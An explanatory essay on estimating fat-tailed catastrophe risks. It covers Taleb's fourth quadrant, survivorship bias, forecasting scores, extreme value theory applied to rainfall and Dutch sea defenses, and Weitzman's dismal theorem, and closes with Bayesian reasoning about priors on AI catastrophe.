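These arguments imply that statistics is safe to use only in some cases. To identify them, *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) sorts decisions by whether the size of an event matters or only its occurrence, and random quantities by how fat their tails are.

| | Only occurrence matters | Size matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | Casino bets: forecasts are safe | Forecasts mostly work |
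| Fat or unknown tail | Fixed-sum bets on a market crash: errors do little harm | Wars, epidemics, most insurance: the fourth quadrant |

Taleb recommends using the best model available in the first three quadrants. In the fourth, he prefers no model to a bad one, because a precise-looking number encourages people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Quantities with unknown distributions also belong in the bottom row.

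Even under a fat tail, a wrong probability makes little difference to a bet with a small fixed payout. The eight made-up losses used earlier to illustrate the Hill estimator gave two estimates of the chance of a loss above $1 billion, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 800. For a bet that pays $1 if such a loss happens, the expected payouts differ by about a tenth of a cent. The error matters much more when the fixed stake is enormous. If the event is the destruction of a city, the two estimates give expected losses that differ by a factor of six, and that is a large difference. A yes/no question removes the uncertainty about severity but not the relative error in the probability.

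Since nobody can change the distribution, Taleb advises changing the payoff, for instance by capping the payout of an insurance contract. The table shows the average loss above a threshold, in multiples of that threshold, with and without a cap at 100 times the threshold.

| α | Average loss without a cap | Average loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 5.5 |
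| 1 | infinite | 5.6 |

With the cap, an analyst can get a usable estimate of the average loss without knowing whether the exponent is 1 or 1.1. Investors can limit their losses in a similar way by keeping 90% of their money in government bills and taking large risks with only the remaining 10%. Taleb also recommends spare capital, spare capacity and less debt, since a small modeling error can ruin a bank that holds only as much capital as its model requires.

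A contractual cap protects the insurer but does not reduce the damage, because somebody else bears the losses above the cap. Taleb notes that an insurer can still get into trouble if many capped claims arrive together. No contract limits the total losses from an epidemic or a war, so limiting exposure requires physical measures that stop the harm from spreading.

### Ruinous losses are missing from survivors' records

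A bankrupt firm no longer reports its losses. Taleb argues that the histories of surviving firms therefore make their business look safer and more profitable than it is. He mentions a friend who bought a package of subprime loans because 30 years of history supposedly showed the trade was safe.

Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of ruin every year. After 30 years, about 740 remain. Their combined records cover some 22,000 firm-years and contain no ruins, although the true rate was 1% throughout. Collecting more records from survivors would not correct this error, whereas a longer record reduces ordinary sampling error because it eventually includes the missing events.

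Researchers can correct the bias if they also include the records of the 260 failed firms. But nobody can do this for a disaster that leaves no one to record it. Taleb makes this point about risks to humanity's existence, which cannot appear in past data. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an equally long record kept by an outside observer would be.

### Good forecasts of the wrong quantity

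Psychologists call forecasters calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, points out that each forecast adds at most 1 to the sum being averaged, however destructive the event. The score therefore behaves like a thin-tailed quantity even when the losses do not.

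Suppose an accident costing more than $1 million has a 10% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 10% every year is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.09, however much the accidents cost. But if the costs follow a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, the expected yearly loss is $300,000. If α = 1.1 it is $1.1 million, and if α = 1 it is infinite.

Taleb's own examples come from finance. In one, a contract pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move. In a week with five moves of 1 and two of 0, the holder gains 2. In a week with six moves of 0 and one of 5, the holder loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so a forecast that the average will stay below 1 is correct both times. Taleb compares this to XIV, an investment product that collapsed in February 2018 after a sudden jump in market volatility. Morgan Stanley correctly expected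 property prices to fall in 2007, but it lost about $10 billion because it had arranged its bets to profit from a mild decline and lose from a severe one.

The probability of a large event and the loss expected from it can even move in opposite directions, so tracking only the probability can make a risk seem to fall when the expected loss from large events has risen. Suppose losses are lognormal and σ rises from 1 to 4 while the mean stays the same. The chance of a loss above the mean falls from 31% to 2%, but the share of the expected loss from such losses rises from 69% to 98%.

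Taleb is right that we can learn almost nothing about the expected loss from a yes/no forecast at one threshold. We can learn more from forecasts at many thresholds, since the expected loss equals the area under the curve showing the probability of exceeding each loss size. But if α = 1.1 and the harm has no known upper limit, even accurate forecasts for every size up to 1,000 times the threshold would leave out almost half of the expected loss.

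### The exchange with Tetlock

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Taleb and several co-authors called this research a "masquerade" that used sports-like contests to assess tail risk. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon be resolved, and never to assess tail risk. Experts chose events they considered 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the average Brier scores of Tetlock's program were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, a control group and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

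Tetlock and colleagues argue that better forecasts and awareness of systemic risk are compatible. Policymakers have to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch more real threats, and better forecasters raise fewer of them at any given level of caution. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats also raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

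If one suspected threat in 1,000 is real, these rates imply about 320 false alarms for every real threat that superforecasters catch, and about 620 for ordinary forecasters. Halving the false alarms would save a great deal of money, but nearly every alarm would still be false. The calculation also assumes that skill at ordinary questions carries over to questions about rare events. Tetlock and colleagues say that nobody has tested this, and they expect the benefit of their methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer.

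A tournament of the same size could hardly provide such a test. If 400 independent events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, there is a 67% probability that none happens, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, that probability is 96%. The Brier score also barely penalizes a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000. The average loss is less than a millionth of a point per question. For tail risks, Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking for whole distributions of outcomes and using logarithmic scores, which heavily penalize forecasters who give a tiny probability to something that then happens. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk and that tournaments are incompatible with methods such as extreme value theory.

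Tetlock and colleagues argue more convincingly that precaution itself requires judgments of probability. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some warnings are frivolous and reserve their precautionary advice for fat-tailed processes that can multiply through a whole system. But this restriction doesn't set a threshold for how implausible a story about such a process must be before one may ignore it. Without a threshold, anyone who can imagine a worst case could veto any technology, and Tetlock and colleagues give genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples. Limiting exposure also costs money, so a government has to choose which threats to address first.

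Better probabilities can help with that choice even when the expected loss is unknown. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If the likely severity stayed the same, the expected loss would have risen tenfold, whatever its actual value. This holds only if the average severity is finite. If it is infinite, the expected loss is infinite at both 1% and 10%, and the president would have to compare the chances of exceeding particular death tolls instead.

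## The view that tails can be extrapolated with extreme value theory

Some decisions, such as how high to build a dike, require a probability for events larger than any on record. Nuclear regulators require estimates of the sea level that has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year, according to *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022). No tide gauge has run for close to that many years. Extreme value theory relies on a theorem that, above a high enough threshold, the tails of almost all continuous textbook distributions take the same mathematical form, with only two unknown numbers. Analysts estimate these numbers from the largest observations and extend the resulting curve beyond the data.

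### The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem

Balkema and de Haan published the theorem in 1974, and Pickands in 1975. It concerns the excess X − u, the amount by which an observation exceeds a threshold u. As u rises toward the largest possible value of X, which is infinity for a fat tail, the distribution of the excess approaches a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

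The scale σ depends on the threshold. The shape parameter ξ does not, and it determines the type of tail.

| Shape parameter | Tail above the threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Fat, with tail exponent α = 1/ξ | Pareto, Student's t |
| ξ = 0 | Exponential, exp(−y/σ) | Normal, lognormal |
| ξ < 0 | Ends at a distance σ/\|ξ\| above u | Uniform |

The ordinary Pareto distribution is the special case in which σ = ξu.

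The theorem's role for extremes is similar to that of the central limit theorem for averages. An analyst doesn't need to know the distribution of ordinary events, and doesn't have to decide in advance whether the tail is fat, because the estimate of ξ can be positive, zero or negative. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds exactly above u, it also holds above every higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u), so moderately large events carry information about much larger ones.

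*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) states the theorem as uniform convergence, so "approaches" means that the largest gap between the true and the approximate probability shrinks to zero. This limits the absolute error but not the relative error. For example, if one exceedance in 10,000 reaches a given size, a gap of 0.001 is ten times the probability of reaching that size.

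### What the theorem assumes

For a fat tail, the required regularity is that for every fixed x > 1,

P(X > tx) / P(X > t) → x^(−α) as t → ∞

This is the definition of a fat tail with a slowly varying L(x), written as a limit. Boucheron and Thomas note that it holds if and only if the excesses converge to a Pareto distribution. For fat tails, the theorem's assumption is therefore equivalent to its conclusion, so the case for using the theorem depends on how many distributions satisfy the assumption.

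Some distributions do not satisfy this assumption. If P(X > x) = 1/ln x, the tail is too fat for any generalized Pareto distribution. If P(X > x) = (1 + 0.1 · sin(ln x))/x, the tail oscillates around a power law and the ratio above never converges. This second violation is nearly harmless, since the probability always stays within 10% of 1/x. The kinked tail described earlier does satisfy the assumption, but anyone whose observations all lie below the kink would extrapolate it wrongly. Whether the tail is already regular at the threshold therefore matters more to a forecaster than whether it eventually becomes regular.

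No finite sample can settle either point, because the assumption is about a limit. Some distributions that match the true one up to the largest observation become regular beyond it, and others never do. Goodness-of-fit tests can reject a generalized Pareto distribution within the range of the data, but passing one gives no information about larger sizes.

### Choosing, fitting, checking and extrapolating

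Belzile and Davison illustrate the procedure with daily rainfall in the Italian city of Padova. Their data contain 3,311 summer totals above 2 mm from 1878 to 2016. An analysis has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold. At 13.6 mm, 663 of the totals exceed it.
2. Fit σ and ξ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. Here ξ is 0.08.
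3. Check the fit. Estimates of ξ should stay about the same at higher thresholds, and a plot of the average excess against the threshold should be roughly straight.
4. Extrapolate by multiplying the yearly number of exceedances by the fitted probability of reaching a given size.

Each year, the wettest summer day has a 1% chance of exceeding the 100-year level. The table gives this level for four of the study's thresholds. The last column extends the same fits to the 10,000-year level, using the scale implied by each published 100-year level.

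| Threshold | Exceedances | ξ | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 mm | 663 | 0.08 | 110 mm | about 220 mm |
| 22.5 mm | 332 | 0.12 | 115 mm | about 260 mm |
| 37.9 mm | 100 | 0.24 | 125 mm | about 400 mm |
| 53.1 mm | 34 | 0.09 | 117 mm | about 250 mm |

The 100-year levels agree well, but with 139 years of data they involve no real extrapolation. At 10,000 years, the highest estimate is almost twice the lowest.

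Estimates from methods based on the Hill estimator varied far more on the same data, with 100-year levels from 48 to 348 mm. These methods assume a pure power law from the threshold upward, which fits these data badly at low thresholds. The record rules out both the lowest and highest estimates. At least 41 days in 139 years exceeded 48 mm, so that can't be the 100-year level. The fit behind the 348 mm estimate implies about 11 days above 118 mm, but the record contains only one. Comparing a fit with the record in this way can't detect an error that begins beyond the range of the data.

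### Dutch sea defenses

After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch government set up the Delta Commission to decide how high the dikes should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig plotted 49 yearly maximum water levels on a scale that turns an exponential tail into a straight line, then extended the line. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) recounts that van Dantzig thought an exponential tail was a poor assumption for very long return periods. A 10,000-year return period is about 200 times as long as a 49-year record. Physical knowledge can supply some of the support for such an extrapolation that the data cannot.

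According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the commission also estimated how high the water could have risen on the night of the storm if every contributing factor had been at its maximum at the same time. For Hoek van Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, the estimate was 5 meters above the national reference level.

Researchers now simulate storms that are missing from the measured record. A seasonal weather forecast soon diverges from the actual weather, but it still describes a season that could have happened. KNMI, the Dutch meteorological institute, calculated that the European weather center's archived forecasts add up to more than 10,000 years. In *Update van de statistiek van extreme zeewaterstand en wind*, de Valk and van den Brink (2023) used about 8,000 simulated years of wind and water levels and corrected them with measurements. They estimated the 10,000-year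 level at Hoek van Holland at 4.61 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The 2017 estimate was 5.09 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

With 8,000 simulated years, a 10,000-year event lies just beyond the data. The extrapolation is credible because large and small surges come from the same process, wind pushing water against the coast. The equations of fluid motion also still apply in a storm stronger than any on record. But all 8,000 years share any errors in the weather and water models. De Valk and van den Brink allow for this in their uncertainty, but their revision of 48 cm is still nearly twice the standard deviation of the older estimate.

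Sea levels are also an easier case than most catastrophes. De Valk and van den Brink fit Weibull-type tails, which are thinner than power laws. With a thin tail, even a large relative error in the probability corresponds to a modest error in height, which builders can cover with a safety margin. The same error with a fat tail can make the estimated size of an event many times too large or too small.

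### The error when the power law is exact

Extrapolating a fat tail works best when the distribution is exactly Pareto above a known threshold. Suppose that k = 50 independent observations exceed the threshold and that the Hill estimate α̂ of the tail index is 1.2. The standard error is about α̂/√k = 1.2/√50 ≈ 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.53.

| Size, in multiples of the threshold | α = 0.87 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.53 | Highest chance divided by lowest |
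|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 34 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,150 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 95 |

If α is 1.2, the largest of 50 such observations is typically about 35 times the threshold. The first row is therefore within the range of the data, where the estimate is useful. In the last row, the chance at one end of the interval is about 95 times the chance at the other. Narrowing that range to within a factor of two in either direction would take about 550 tail observations.

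The expected loss is even more uncertain. The average of the losses above the threshold is 2.9 times the threshold if α = 1.53 and 6 times if α = 1.2, but it is infinite if α is 1 or less, which the interval also includes. Fifty observations from a perfect power law are therefore enough to estimate the exponent to within about 30% and the chance of a very large event to within a factor of ten either way, but not to put an upper bound on the mean.

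These figures depend on knowing that the tail is exactly Pareto. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution means estimating σ as well, which raises the standard error of ξ from ξ/√k to (1 + ξ)/√k, by the large-sample formulas in Belzile and Davison. With 50 observations and ξ = 1/1.2, it rises from 0.12 to 0.26. The corresponding interval for α runs from about 0.75 to 3.1, so we can no longer tell from the data whether even the variance is finite.

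Overestimating α understates the danger, so an engineer may worry about it more than about underestimating α. Gösgens and colleagues therefore multiply the Hill estimate by a factor below 1. They show that this correction gives the best balance between caution and bias among estimators that use the same largest observations and don't depend on the unit of measurement. The probability of overestimating α then falls exponentially as the number of tail observations grows, at a rate the user chooses.

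With 50 observations from an exact Pareto tail, multiplying the estimate of α by 0.78 limits the chance of overestimating α to 5%. The estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.94, and the estimated chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 640. This cautious estimate may be a sensible basis for a design, but it doesn't help with the expected loss, which is infinite when α is below 1.

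### How the threshold trades bias against variance

In practice the threshold is unknown too. Raising it increases the random error, while lowering it adds bias that more data from the same range won't remove.

The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 observations from a distribution built so that its tail quickly approaches a power law with α = 1 (b = 1 in the Hall–Welsh rate). The Hill estimator estimates ξ = 1/α, which is 1 here.

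| Largest observations used | Random error in ξ | Bias in ξ | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| 126 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.04 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Using 126 observations minimizes the combined error. With 500, the estimates cluster tightly around 0.75 (an exponent of 1.33) and understate by a factor of about six the chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold. A confidence interval that reflects only the random error would be narrow and miss the true value.

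An analyst who knew how fast the bias grows could calculate the best number of observations to use. Belzile and Davison find that estimates of this rate are usually far too noisy to be useful, and that methods work more reliably when they fix it at a plausible value. They reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. In most data the ordinary part of the distribution passes gradually into the tail, so there is no "correct threshold" to find. Analysts often ignore the uncertainty that their choice of threshold introduces.

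In Belzile and Davison's simulations, maximum likelihood estimates of high quantiles got worse when ξ was 0.5 or more, which means a tail exponent of 2 or less. They add that such tails are rare in applications. This may be true of rainfall and rivers, but the result matters for catastrophes because tails this heavy have infinite variance, which makes expected losses hard to estimate.

### What adaptive methods guarantee

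Adaptive methods use the data to set k, the number of largest observations included in the estimate. The rule that Lederer and colleagues proposed in 2025 starts with a small k and moves up through a list of candidates, comparing each new Hill estimate with all the earlier ones. It continues as long as random error can explain the differences. When a difference is too large, the new estimate is probably biased, and the rule returns to the previous candidate.

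This guarantee requires only independent observations and a fat tail in the sense of the limit above, whereas earlier guarantees for such rules required assumptions about how quickly the tail approaches a power law. Its benchmark is k\*, the largest candidate for which the bias is no greater than the random error. If k\* is large, then with a probability that the user sets, the error of the adaptive estimate is at most about three times the error bound for k\*.

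This guarantee requires many tail observations. With ten candidates and 95% confidence, the rule cannot consider fewer than about 40. The simplest version of the bound applies only if k\* is above roughly 330, and it takes a k\* of about 3,000 to guarantee that the estimate of ξ is within 50% of the true value. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst-case limits, and the rule did particularly well in simulations with badly behaved distributions. But few records of catastrophes could meet the guarantee's conditions.

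Nobody can determine k\* from the data either. Lederer and colleagues conjecture that no universal method can give a lower limit for it without further assumptions. The guarantee also holds only once the sample reaches a size that depends on the unknown distribution, so it doesn't cover a kink beyond the data.

### The exchange between Ioannidis and Taleb

In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and Taleb debated what extreme value theory could contribute during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both thought forecasting had failed. According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), published by the forecasting institute that hosted the debate, Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected in principle to basing pandemic decisions on single-number forecasts.

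In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) listed some large forecasting errors. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the US state of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. They accepted that governments might act on extreme scenarios while a disease was still poorly understood, but wanted implausible scenarios dropped as evidence came in. They also attacked Cirillo and Taleb's analysis of 72 historical epidemics, which estimated α below 1. They saw "astounding selection bias" in the sample because historians remember the worst epidemics, and thought that thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths had probably gone unrecorded.

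In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied that extreme value theory focuses on extremes by design, and that the analysis covered only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. They also drew random groups of 30 from the 72 epidemics, and the estimates of α barely changed.

The reply works for small outbreaks, because events below the threshold don't affect the estimated exponent, but not for missing events above the threshold. Suppose that an epidemic ten times as deadly is twice as likely to enter the historical record. The exponent in the record is then 0.3 lower than the true one, so a true α of 1.2 appears as 0.9, which implies an infinite mean when the real mean is finite. Random groups drawn from the same record all have this bias, so their agreement shows that no single epidemic drives the result, but not that the record is representative.

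Taleb and colleagues also claimed more generally that tail parameters can be estimated "rather rapidly" even where averages cannot. This is correct for an exact power law. The Hill estimator averages logarithms, which have a thin tail, so the estimate converges even if the variable's mean is infinite. Halving the error in α then takes only four times as much data, far less than the average needs when α is close to 1. But the exceedance probability can still be very uncertain, as the 95-fold range from 50 observations shows.

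The claim seems to contradict the 2009 version of Taleb's paper on the fourth quadrant, whose abstract refers to the "un-computability" of the role of tail events. Much of the conflict disappears because the earlier paper is about how much rare events contribute to averages, variances and higher moments, while the later one is about the tail exponent α. One can be confident that α is below 1 and therefore that there is no finite mean to estimate.

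Part of the conflict remains, because Taleb also argued in the earlier paper that many distributions can produce the same observations and that each extrapolates differently beyond them. As the lower bounds on estimation error confirm, this objection applies to the exponent as much as to the mean. In 2020, Taleb and colleagues avoided it by defining fat-tailed variables as those with a regular tail. They also cited Dutch dikes as a model of sound practice, but the equations of fluid motion give independent reasons to expect regularity in that case, while a list of 72 epidemics gives no such reasons for epidemics.

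Ioannidis and colleagues pointed out that a once-in-20,000-years flood could still come next week, so planners of the dikes have to decide whether to prepare for an event with a chance of 0.1%, 0.001% or far less, and how much to spend on it. They can use extreme value theory to estimate the flood size for each probability, but the choice among them depends on what protection costs and what it prevents.

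## The view that a probability can always be stated but rests on the prior

A planner can estimate the chance of an unprecedented flood or epidemic without deciding which tail is the true one. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst gives each candidate tail a weight (the prior), adjusts the weights as data arrive (giving the posterior), and uses the adjusted weights to average the probabilities that the candidates imply. This method gives a probability for any event, however far beyond the record, but the further out the event lies, the more the answer depends on the prior.

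### Averaging over two tails

Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to two Pareto tails with the same threshold, one with α = 1 and one with α = 2. The chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold is 1 in 1,000 under the first and 1 in 1,000,000 under the second, so the average is about 5 in 10,000. Averaging the exponents instead gives α = 1.5 and a chance of about 1 in 32,000, which is 16 times lower. The table shows how the result changes with the weight on α = 1. Expected losses are in multiples of the threshold, and the last column caps losses at a million times the threshold.

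| Weight on α = 1 | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 1,000 | Expected loss | Expected loss with a cap at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 18 | 1 in 2,000 | infinite | 8.4 |
| 10% | 1 in 53 | 1 in 9,900 | infinite | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1 in 92 | 1 in 91,000 | infinite | 2.1 |
| 0% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 2.0 |

Raising the weight from 1% to 50% multiplies the probability of an event above 10 times the threshold by five, and that of an event above 1,000 times the threshold by about 45. Without a cap, the expected loss is infinite for any weight above zero, but with the cap it is less sensitive to the weight than either probability.

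Data can change the weights quickly if these two tails are the only candidates. By Bayes' rule, an observation of x times the threshold multiplies the odds in favor of α = 1 by x/2. Fifty typical observations from the thinner tail turn even odds into about 16,000 to 1 against α = 1. The chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold is then just over 1 in 1,000,000, and the prior hardly matters.

The prior matters a great deal for the plain and kinked tails described earlier. They differ only above 100, so fifty observations below that point do not change the weights an analyst gives them. An analyst who began with equal weights puts the chance of exceeding 10,000 at 1 in 20,000, while one who gave the plain tail a weight of 10% gets 1 in 92,000 from the same data.

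### Why the fattest tail dominates far out

Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, gives a short proof that an average of Pareto tails eventually behaves like the fattest of them. With weights w₁, w₂, … and a threshold of 1, the averaged probability is

P(X > x) = w₁ · x^(−α₁) + w₂ · x^(−α₂) + …

If we multiply both sides by x raised to the lowest exponent, the term with that exponent becomes a constant, while all the others shrink to zero as x grows. The lowest exponent therefore determines how fast the average falls when x is large, however small its weight.

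If α = 1 has weight w and α = 2 has the rest, the fatter tail contributes more than half of the probability of exceeding any level above (1 − w)/w times the threshold. That point is 99 times the threshold for a weight of 1%, and about 16,000 times for the weight that remains after the fifty observations above. More data can move the point further out but can't remove it.

Taleb concludes that a variable that "could be" power-law distributed is power-law distributed, with the lowest possible exponent. This is true of the analyst's averaged forecast but not of the events, whose true exponent may well be 2. The lowest possible exponent is the lowest one the analyst has allowed, so adding a tail with α = 0.5 and a weight of one in a billion changes the forecast's exponent without any new evidence.

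Uncertainty about the standard deviation also fattens thin tails. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2011) gives the example of a normal distribution whose standard deviation is estimated at 1.5, an estimate that may be 20% too high or too low. Averaging the two possibilities makes a value above 6 about seven times as likely. Taleb then adds an error to the error rate, another error to that one, and so on. If every level has the same proportional error, the variance grows without limit, even when that error is only 0.01%. But with an error this small, it takes about 69 million levels to double the variance, and if the errors shrink fast enough at higher levels, the variance stays finite. The result therefore depends on a prior assumption about how the errors behave at higher levels.

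### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman applied similar reasoning to climate change. He asked how much consumption people should give up today for one extra unit in a future that may be disastrous. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion and is commonly set to about 2. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption is a tenth of today's as it is today. Apart from a discount for impatience, the amount people should give up is the average of C^(−η), which equals the average of exp(−ηY), where Y = ln C.

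The dismal theorem is that this average can be infinite. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Y is normal with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
2. Suppose instead that s is unknown and the analyst has n past values of Y. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k), because only priors of this form give the same answer in every unit of measurement.
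3. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the n observations. Averaging the normal curve over the values of s that remain possible gives a Student's t distribution, whose density falls like |Y|^(−(n+k)).
4. As Y goes to minus infinity, exp(−ηY) grows exponentially while the density falls only as a power. The average is therefore infinite for every sample size n.

Weitzman extends the result to other distributions with an unknown scale and credits John Geweke with first describing the normal case in 2001. The power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, so consumption itself has a fatter tail than any Pareto distribution.

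The theorem holds for any n, but the infinity matters in practice only when n is small. Suppose the observed standard deviation of Y is 0.2, the mean is 0, η = 2 and k = 1. With 50 observations, lower levels of consumption add less and less to the average until consumption falls to about a hundred-billionth of today's, below which they add more and more. With five observations, this reversal happens at about 5% of today's consumption, so the infinity becomes a practical problem. Weitzman treats n as a loose measure of how much science has learned, so nobody can count it for the climate.

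To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which society has in effect died. This minimum depends on λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower probability of that outcome. When η = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Estimates of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100, which gives a minimum of about 1%. If civilization is worth ten times as much per person, the minimum is about 0.1%. Formally, the theorem is that the average grows without limit as λ does, whatever the sample size.

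### Bounded utility and bounded harm

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, objects to both parts of the argument. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that under Weitzman's utility function, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is very expensive. Physics may also limit the harm, and Nordhaus uses ice-core records to derive an upper limit of about 12 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

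Nordhaus also argues that a fat tail alone does not make the average infinite. If falls in consumption follow a Pareto tail, the average of C^(−η) is finite when the tail exponent is above η. (Nordhaus's condition is too lenient by one, because he confuses the exponent of the density with that of the tail.) In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, the estimated exponent for large ten-year falls in output per person was between 3.7 and 4.5, safely above 2. For the very largest falls it was 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, so it isn't clearly above 2. These were also national crises, during which the rest of the world could still send food and money.

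The economist Robert Pindyck accepts that the tail may be fat but denies that an extra unit of consumption could be infinitely valuable. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) compares an exponential and a Pareto distribution for warming, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. It assumes that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of today's level. The table, calculated from Pindyck's formulas with η = 2, shows the average value of an extra unit of consumption if that value stops rising once consumption falls below a certain level.

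| Level at which the value stops rising | Exponential | Pareto, α = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's consumption | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

In the first row, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one because it makes moderate warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine the right policy, and he knows of no data that could show which distribution is correct.

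### Weitzman's reply

The lower rows of the same table support Weitzman's answer to these objections. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he accepts that limiting utility or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity. The result is a finite number that depends heavily on where the limit lies. Under the Pareto distribution, moving the limit from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption raises the value almost fivefold, and nobody knows which limit is right. Pindyck's simple model reaches these rows only with absurd amounts of warming, but damage at lower temperatures could be worse than the model assumes.

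Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls the infinity "a side show" and gives an example without one. The example compares a normal and a Pareto distribution for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, both with a median of 3 °C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The chance of exceeding 10 °C is 7 in 10 million under the normal distribution and 1.4% under the Pareto. Weighting the two equally gives 0.7%, almost all of it from the Pareto. Weitzman argues that a policymaker who is equally unsure about the two should therefore lean toward the fat-tailed conclusion.

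This reply supports the claim that the answer is sensitive to assumptions, but not the stronger claim that fat tails override everything else. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) tested both claims by putting fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs into a numerical model. The welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but the discount rate still mattered under some plausible assumptions. Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman doesn't want to abandon such analysis either, but wants economists to show how much their results change with the assumed tail.

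### Models that fit the past equally well

A recent essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, makes a related argument about the chance that AI destroys humanity. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two models by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other. If a model that predicts disaster and a model that predicts safety fit the history of AI so far about equally well, this ratio is close to 1, and another year without disaster barely changes the odds.

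How much a year without a catastrophe tells us depends on how likely each model made such a year. Suppose one model gives a catastrophe a 1% chance every year, another gives it a 0.01% chance, and both start with a weight of 50%. The weight on the more dangerous model falls to 47.5% after 10 years without a catastrophe, 27% after 100, and 0.7% after 500. But if the dangerous model predicts no catastrophe until AI reaches some level of ability, safe years before that point do not lower its weight below 50%. The essay's claim that even a thousand safe years would not override the priors is true only for models with such a threshold.

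The essay traces differences in priors to differences in what people regard as simple. One formal approach halves a model's prior weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A disaster scenario may be short to describe in one set of concepts and long in another, and a difference of ten bits changes the odds about a thousandfold. The number of bits needed to translate between the two sets of concepts limits how far the priors can differ, but this limit can be very loose. The essay does not measure how far actual forecasters' priors differ.

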